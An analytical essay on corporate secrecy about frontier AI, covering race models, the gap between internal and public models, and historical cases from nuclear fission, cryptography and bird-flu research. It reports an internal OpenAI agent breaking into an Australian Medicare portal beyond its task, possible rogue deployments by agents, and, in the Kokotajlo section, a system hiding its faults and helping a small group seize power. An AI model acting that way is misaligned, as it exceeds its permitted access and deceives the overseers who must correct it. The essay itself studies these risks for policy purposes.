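Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem as evidence that developers respond to news of a competitor's progress. But OpenAI was applying an existing model to a new problem, which is weaker evidence that such news would make a company train its next model sooner or test it less. Ding also concedes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

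Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. A rival can also infer from it that the laboratory is probably quite advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. That gives the rival a reason to hurry, though the confirmed danger is also a reason to be careful. The most advanced laboratories lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. A rival that understands this infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

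Voluntary warnings make accidents less likely overall if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it. Warning has a downside for the laboratory, so it wouldn't warn if it expected the rival's response to cancel out the protection. In the paper's numerical example, the rival speeds up after about 11% of such warnings. But if outside rewards for warning are large enough, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk of an accident rises.

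Publicity is one such reward, and AI companies get a lot of it by announcing dangerous models. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a company that gains customers by describing a danger may publish even when the effect on its competitors outweighs the benefit to defenders.

### Companies that misjudge each other

In the models, a team with no information about a particular rival still knows the true range of capabilities that rival might have. Real competitors can be badly wrong about that range. In the first model, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win the race. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

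Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

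The disclosure would have had to be credible, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had publicly boasted about how many missiles his factories produced. AI companies have a similar reason to exaggerate, since customers and investors prefer the leader. An announcement that nobody can check may therefore increase a competitor's fears instead of correcting them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Sputnik as a case where learning of a rival's progress intensified a race. The Soviet satellite's launch in 1957 showed the United States that the race was close and led it to hurry its own programme. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit it.

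There is little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants to play a race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback at the end. The data did not support either of the researchers' preregistered predictions, that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

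In a further analysis not planned in advance, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had chosen it and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. This fits the idea that competitors respond to each other's progress. It also suggests that they respond to each other's precautions, so news that a rival is being careful might make a race safer. But players could always see their opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show what effect secrecy would have had.

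### Agreeing to slow down

Neither of the older models lets competitors make a deal and check that the other side is keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Since then, several company leaders have said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

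*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that develop AI at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would destroy both firms' profits grows as the technology advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out only after a delay, a firm that stops alone falls behind and remains exposed to the risk its rival is creating. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone, and if both race forever, disaster is certain.

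Faster news about a rival doesn't always help. A firm that doubts its rival would ever stop may prefer to keep going until it sees proof, and faster news makes waiting more attractive. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, willing firms can still stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile once the delay falls to about 0.56.

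*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, directly addresses the internal-to-public gap. The paper assumes that safety research advances at a fixed speed and that danger arises when AI capabilities get ahead of it. Each firm can either race or keep pace with safety research, and its rival sees its progress only when it deploys a model. Until then, the firm can speed up unnoticed. If safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work over a rival that keeps pace with safety research.

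The effect of the delay depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown even if the delay is very short. When it is high enough, they can sustain one however long the delay is. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown holds only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal progress, because this would shorten the delay.

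In this model, openness makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one, because racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay. The analysis of hidden progress also assumes that only deployed AI systems create risk, so it leaves out accidents with systems that only staff can use.

Other bargains also require competitors to know which of them is ahead. *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one in which the trailing state gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Knowing a rival's capabilities may not be enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could convince a rival that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage, so that the rival has less reason to attack first.

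### Adding a regulator

These models all deal with what competitors learn. None includes an authority that can set limits for every competitor, so none directly shows what happens when a company informs a regulator. Adding such an authority to the worked example changes the result a great deal.

For the two teams with full enmity and a lead of 0.3, if an authority could inspect both teams' precautions and forbid any safety level below 0.4, the follower could no longer threaten to abandon its precautions altogether. The leader could then choose a safety level of 0.7, the legal minimum plus its lead, and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, even though the teams would know as much about each other as before. A minimum just above 0.7 would let the leader be completely safe.

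The result depends on which competitors the authority can regulate. If the minimum of 0.4 applies only to the leader, the follower can win by dropping its safety level to just below 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises above 0.9. A government that regulates its own companies but has no influence over a close foreign competitor could face this problem.

The authority here needs to know how careful each team is being, and it can learn that without either team learning more about the other. Ding likewise finds that offering laboratories a confidential way to warn defenders can make rivals less likely to speed up. The race models therefore give a company a possible reason to keep its progress from competitors, but no reason to keep its safety practices from a regulator, unless the regulator is likely to leak them.

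## The argument that company secrecy delays government awareness

A regulator can only set limits on AI development that it knows about. Critics of secrecy argue that governments find out too late, and that this is dangerous even if secrecy also slows some rivals. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capabilities exist inside companies for some time before outsiders learn of them.
2. A model can do harm during that time, because the company is already using it.
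3. Governments wouldn't learn of the capability soon enough by other means.
4. Governments would do something useful if they knew.

Even if models were harmless until release, an early warning would still help a government prepare for it. The argument could therefore hold in a weaker form without premise 2, but it depends on the other three.

### How long capabilities stay inside

The best-known estimate of how far companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones is a guess by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 he wrote in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the gap was typically about three to nine months, but he gave no data for the figure.

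METR later compared internal and public models directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined the strongest models that four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were using internally. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models and probably 16 hours or more for the internal ones. At an 80% success rate, the figures were about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 hours for internal ones.

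Turning that difference into months requires a rate of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would need about a month and a half to get from 12 hours to 16, and between three and a half and five months to get from 1.5 hours to 3 or 4. This rough calculation suggests a gap towards the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, or a little below it. However, METR's range of uncertainty for the public models alone ran from 5 to 61 hours, and progress may have been slower in early 2026.

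A more recent comparison, in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, covers only Anthropic. It uses a METR chart of the company's models to compare the best internal and public ones on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. Index points don't translate directly into months. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the comparison misses any earlier period when only a few could.

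The gap between discovery and disclosure varies with the kind of news. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after finding it. A company has strong reason to publicise a famous proof and less reason to publicise an ability that might alarm customers or regulators, although Anthropic did publicise such an ability in Claude Mythos Preview. The average gap could therefore be short even if the gap is long for the capabilities that most concern governments.

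### What a few months can hide

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then

growth during the gap = 2^(gap in months / 3.6).

Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The last column of the table uses that figure to illustrate how far ahead an internal model could be, but the column doesn't report a measurement of any real model.

| Gap | Growth in task length | Internal time horizon if the public one is 27 hours |
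|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours |

Suppose the best internal model is nine months ahead of the public ones. An official who judged AI by its public models would think it could do tasks that take a skilled person most of a working week, when the internal model could do tasks that take nearly four weeks.

The official would be wrong about task length, which is only loosely related to danger. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model with three times the time horizon isn't three times as good at attacking a power grid. Some of the measured ability also isn't real. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% illegitimate.

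Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a gap of a given length hides more when progress is faster. If time horizons took 7.2 months to double, a six-month gap would hide growth of only 1.8 times instead of 3.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. A reporting delay that was tolerable in 2025 may therefore leave a government much further behind now.

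### Whether commerce closes the gap

Defenders of the companies reply that no business can afford to withhold its best product. OpenAI's behaviour with GPT-6 Astra supports them, because it released the model despite the advantage of keeping it to itself. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while customers couldn't use it. He added that the productivity gain had brought some of his team's plans forward by six months.

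Patel expects this to change. Releasing a model takes work that contributes nothing to AI research, such as building filters against misuse, designing interfaces, dealing with lawyers and training the model to make presentations. A company trying to reach superintelligence first might prefer to spend that effort on the next model, since the long-term profits would far exceed those from the current one. It might also fear provoking the government with each release that replaced more workers. It could still earn some revenue by selling an older model.

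Safety fears give some staff another reason to oppose release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. If the companies share those fears, they may keep their strongest models internal indefinitely.

That would be a gap in access, but governments could still know about the models. OpenAI, for example, has publicly announced the existence of its unreleased mathematical model. But commercial pressure mostly encourages companies to reveal what their models can do, and gives them little reason to reveal an accident or how much of their research they have handed over to AI.

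### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that companies' safety policies concentrated too much on testing models before release. It compared this approach to crash-testing cars, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can also endanger people who have never used it. Thieves could steal the weights, even after the company stopped using the model, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, could pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training, before anyone had tested it.

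Internal use of AI has become extensive since METR described these possibilities. Liberty cites OpenAI figures that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. METR concluded from its study of the four companies that in early 2026 their internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

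Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is even more dangerous when used for AI research, because it could plant hidden flaws in its successor. He sees no reason to trust a company's monitors to catch sabotage in its own data centre if they can't catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon.

Internal use does need reliable monitoring, but releasing a model also exposes it to millions of strangers, some of whom will work hard to get around its safeguards. A company could reasonably decide that a model was safe for a few hundred vetted researchers and unsafe for everyone else. However, nobody outside the company can question that decision if they don't know the model exists.

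The company may also be unaware of the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before deployment could miss dangerous capabilities because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A government that relied entirely on the company's reports would then miss them too.

### The Medicare breach

The clearest case so far of a government learning late about an AI incident began in Australia on 19 June 2026. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

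OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal-only model without the safeguards it applies to public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The company's own review found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information.

In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Information Age used them to reconstruct most of the following timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

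| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | No one new, because the email went unnoticed |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
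| 15 September | The team confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | The agency |
| 19 September | News reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials | The central government |
| 23 September | Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, disclosed the breach at the United Nations | The public |

The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it emailed the agency, and the last 9 inside the Australian government. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, but its security team may have found it earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum.

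Slow detection therefore probably caused most of the delay. A law requiring OpenAI to report breaches immediately could have shortened the delay by about four weeks, but the company couldn't have reported something it hadn't noticed. OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents as they worked, instead of reviewing their records afterwards, to avoid the earlier weeks of delay.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the four weeks to hide the breach. It eventually reported the breach voluntarily and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But it sent the report to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the email described a "security vulnerability". ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese complained the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for both the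 breach and its response.

The delay mattered even though the agent seems to have done little damage. For 12 weeks, anyone else who found the same weakness could presumably have used it. Services Australia was already strengthening the portal's security on 14 September, the first working day after its staff found the email. It could have started in August if OpenAI had written then.

Australian officials also wanted some control over the timing. In their messages, they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

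### Other ways to find out

The published timeline does not indicate that Services Australia noticed the break-in on its own. If the agency that runs the portal could miss it, a government is unlikely to discover events inside a foreign company's data centre without help. Officials can see how many data centres a company is building, but the buildings look much the same whether the company is using them to serve customers or to train a secret model.

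One reply to this argument is that companies already brief officials privately, which is the most obvious alternative to public disclosure. This is partly true of the US executive. American officials reportedly saw Astra before its release, and CAISI has tested other models under voluntary agreements. The reply is hard to test further because there is little public evidence of what companies tell officials in private. It doesn't hold for Australia, whose officials had no such warning about the agent that broke into their portal.

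A company may also have to tell its investors something that governments would want to know. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, it stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Any legislator or foreign ministry could read these filings.

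Outside evaluators are another source of information, though a slower one. METR finished examining the four companies' models in mid-March 2026 and published its report on 19 May. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues found later in the year, time horizons would have grown by about half between those dates.

Evaluators can't always publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Government readers could learn that research was accelerating, but couldn't fully check why METR thought so.

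Finally, employees talk to outsiders. Mills found more than two dozen sources, which suggests that a company would struggle to keep a serious internal concern secret for long. But an anonymous warning rarely contains enough detail for an official to act on.

By late 2026, governments didn't need secret information to know that AI was improving very quickly. But without it, they couldn't easily get details about a particular model or incident, and the third premise is strongest for such details.

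### Who would be told, and who would not

Kokotajlo's essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. He predicts that a company with AGI would try to keep it secret while using it to build something even more powerful. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash and faster competition, and might also fear that their opponents would shut them down. Even so, he doesn't expect companies to keep everyone in government ignorant.

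He argues that they would still tell the White House about the project, to protect themselves. A president who learned about it from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew, and had agreed to help keep the technology from China, would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Congress and the public would still not know about it.

A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. These decision-makers might also have to choose whose side an AI should take in a dispute between the company and the government, or whether to pay for a redesign that would make the AI's thinking easier to monitor but make the AI less powerful. The president would lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence and would hesitate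 to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably end up with a misaligned system, one that doesn't have the goals its makers intended, and believe it was safe. They would want to believe they hadn't taken huge risks, and the system might hide its faults. Developers can correct faults they can see, but even one fault that a highly capable system actively conceals could be catastrophic. His rough probabilities for the possible outcomes are not much use, because they add up to 95% and two are for categories he doesn't define.

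He also worries that if the system works as intended, a tiny group would control an AI that could help them take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to misuse it. For example, people who feared prosecution for their earlier recklessness could ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because he expected it to intensify the race, which somebody careless or power-hungry would then win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that competitors would race about as hard as they could whatever the leader announced. He also thought China would probably find out through spying anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public ignorant.

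He also decided that he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had assumed the solution was for good people to build AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse it. He also thinks his earlier view of openness was too simple, because a company can tell the public what its systems can do, and let scientists study them, without giving terrorists the weights.

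The claim about competitors is the weakest part of the argument, since companies still seem to have precautions they could drop. The distinction between revealing a capability and releasing the weights is much stronger, and Bostrom makes a similar one. Kokotajlo also estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of safety. He doesn't explain the figure, and he says he isn't confident in his conclusions.

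Events since April 2025 have only partly matched Kokotajlo's predictions. Most Anthropic employees could use the internal models on METR's chart, so knowledge of them wasn't limited to a few teams. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that AI is speeding up their research. Altman's reported visit to Washington fits the prediction that the executive branch would hear first, but OpenAI published Astra's mathematical results within days, so Congress didn't have to wait long. None of this refutes his predictions, because he was writing about a more capable system than any company has announced and about leaders with more to hide.

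### Whether governments would use the warning

How much an early warning helps depends on how long the response takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in month 0 a company has a model that can break into hospital networks. It starts using the model internally in month 1 and releases it in month 6. Hospitals need four months to strengthen their systems.

If the government finds out at release, the hospitals finish in month 10, after four months of exposure. If the company tells the government privately in month 1, they finish in month 5, before the public can use the model.

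Neither warning would protect a hospital from an accident during internal use in month 1. Hospitals would have had to start preparing three months before the model existed, so the government would have needed a forecast. In January 2025, METR recommended that companies try to predict what their future models will be able to do, and at least test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company.

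Legislation is slower still. A law that takes two years to pass would come into force in month 25 if the warning came in month 1, and in month 30 if the warning came at release. Either date is long after the release. A delay of three to nine months can therefore determine whether defenders fix a weakness in time, but it makes little difference to whether legislators act in time.

Sceptics point out that governments often do nothing even when well informed. METR published its warning about internal models 17 months before one of them broke into the Medicare portal. Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, although by then AI's rapid progress was common knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that makes some hesitation reasonable. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people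 exposed to serious harm.

A government might also use early knowledge badly. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the White House knows about the project and helps keep it secret, and the military wants the AI for the next war. In that case, telling only the executive branch would do little for safety.

The Australian response gives the fourth premise some support. Once the government knew about the breach, it set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. General warnings about internal models had been public since early 2025, but Services Australia could protect its portal only after OpenAI told it where the weakness was.

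## What earlier cases of secret research show

Arguments about AI secrecy depend partly on guesses about what rivals and governments would do. Earlier disputes over secrecy in nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu research provide some evidence, because historians and participants have since established much of who knew what and when.

### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split freed enough further neutrons, there would be a chain reaction and possibly an enormous explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep such research from Nazi Germany. Under the plan described in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay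 printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, but later agreed to follow the majority. Several other American and British physicists promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who didn't. On 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons.

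The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that disclosure can prompt rivals to start work, even though the paper didn't explain how to build a bomb. The episode also shows why a voluntary pact is fragile. Joliot expected others to break it, and AI companies have much more money at stake than he did.

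#### The censorship of 1940

When Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised this within weeks. Journal editors sent him papers that might be sensitive, and a committee of scientists decided which to hold back. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would get credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists for holding back their work.

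Smyth's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary. But the committee's job was unusually easy because France's collapse before the German army persuaded many of the doubters, and most American physicists soon moved into war work and had little to publish. The system also came slightly too late to stop a June 1940 paper that described the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material.

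#### The withheld graphite result

A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, so graphite might work. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured much higher absorption in German graphite. Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

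Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, cast doubt on this. Physicists measure a material's tendency to absorb neutrons in millibarns, and a German calculation from 1940 set the limit for a usable carbon moderator at 7.8. Park and colleagues used modern data to correct the wartime measurements and got 7.7 for Bothe's graphite and 4.1 for the best American graphite. Bothe's graphite really was close to useless, because it contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers had exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

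Fermi's figure of 3.0 for pure carbon might still have led a German reader to guess that Bothe's sample was impure. But Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it rejected carbon in February 1942, and concluded that purer graphite was practically impossible to produce. Secrecy about the figure therefore probably did little to hinder Germany. It may have hindered friendly scientists more, since Weart notes that the British and the exiled French also thought carbon an unlikely choice.

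The same could be true of AI methods. A rival without enough advanced chips may gain little from reading about a technique. In that case, the chip shortage would be the real cause of a delay that people attributed to withholding the paper.

#### Spies, silence and Congress

From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb, and controlled its secrets. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, no German or Japanese spy got into it. The Soviet Union had learned in September 1941, before the project formally existed, that Britain and the United States were interested in a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later gave Soviet intelligence detailed designs, and his colleague Theodore Hall separately supplied information that helped confirm them. Both volunteered out of political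 conviction. By the history's estimate, spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He correctly concluded that there must be a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. People often cite this as proof that secrecy can alert the rival it is meant to exclude, though a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books casts doubt on whether the letter was decisive. Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Soviet work still went slowly until August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Stalin ordered a crash programme.

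Manhattan Project officials misjudged how well they had kept the secret. They had opened more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014). Yet an internal history written in 1944 concluded that they had prevented any substantial loss of information to spies (Aftergood, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014). An AI company that has detected no theft could also be overestimating how well it has kept its secrets.

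Most members of Congress knew less about the atomic bomb project than the Soviet government did. According to the journalist Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. In 1943, Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste, had grown suspicious of the project's spending, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to trust the department. Stimson had to brief him about the bomb when Truman became president two years later.

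The project wasn't kept quite as secret as those numbers suggest. Patterson (1945), a War Department memo, records that officials had described it in general terms to a House subcommittee, in closed sessions, and that members had heard a good deal from their constituents. But a rumour about a large project doesn't give legislators enough information to judge whether it is wise. Congress paid for the bomb without debating it, which is close to what Kokotajlo fears for AGI.

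### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments dominated research on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, accepted that the two had worked without access to classified material. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in *Stanford Magazine* that the agency still regarded the technique as classified.

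In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to host talks by Hellman's group, and warned that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA, though a Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but pointed out that Hellman himself could still be jailed. Hellman gave his students' talks for them, and the government took no action.

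#### Voluntary review

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research. When that failed, the agency accepted a voluntary system. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how it worked. Authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes, deletions or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, but was free to ignore the result.

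By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. It still worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough would get through. The review system lasted about a decade and broke down as commercial uses of cryptography multiplied. Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, and that this had limited the damage to intelligence.

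The NSA had more success with technical standards. It tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks came to use widely, from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made a brute-force search 256 times easier. A 48-bit key would have made it about 65,000 times easier. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had weakened the standard. Declassified documents later showed that his denial was misleading at best, but until then customers had little means of checking it.

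#### The earlier discovery at GCHQ

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography before outside researchers did. The agency didn't make this public until 1997.

| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Published by outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | 1970, by James Ellis | 1976, by Diffie and Hellman | 6 years |
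| The method now called RSA | 1973, by Clifford Cocks | 1977, by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | 1974, by Malcolm Williamson | 1976, by Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |

GCHQ's secrecy seems to have kept outsiders from copying its work, but a few academics still had the same ideas. The delay mainly affected businesses and private citizens, who needed to protect their data and might otherwise have had the tools to do so several years earlier.

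Independent discovery is likely in AI too, because several companies with similar talent are working on similar problems. The voluntary review is harder to apply to AI. Wallerstein points out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, that few of those papers caused problems, and that the NSA was expert enough to judge them. No agency could review every AI paper this way. But there are few frontier developers, so a government with equally good experts could more plausibly review what they plan to disclose.

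### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers showing that forms of H5N1 bird flu they had altered could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government relayed this request to the journals, which were free to refuse it.

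Under the plan, scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers would have received them privately. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified and keeping the papers confidential, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard to create one. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly for this reason. Redaction could also have excluded researchers in Indonesia and Vietnam, where people were catching the virus and where the strains used in the experiments had come from.

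The advisory board reversed its position at the end of March, after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Both papers had appeared by late June.

The proposed redaction therefore delayed access to the details by a few months at most. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, so some specialists knew about them before the board gave its advice. The dispute also contributed to a pause of about a year in this kind of research. The pause was harmful if the work helped people prepare for a pandemic, but beneficial if a laboratory accident was the greater danger. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause an outbreak, but that is weak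 evidence that publishing them was worth the risk.

AI companies can control what each audience receives more easily than virologists in one respect, because they can offer restricted access to a model, whereas a scientist who receives a full paper can copy it. But a written account of a dangerous method is no easier to contain in AI than in virology. In either field, officials need to choose the recipients and arrange secure channels before the dangerous result arrives.

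### Kantrowitz and the weapon of openness

Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes on the power of insiders, made a general case against secrecy in "The Weapon of Openness" (1989). He defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepts that openness helps a country's adversaries, but argues that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from it than they do.

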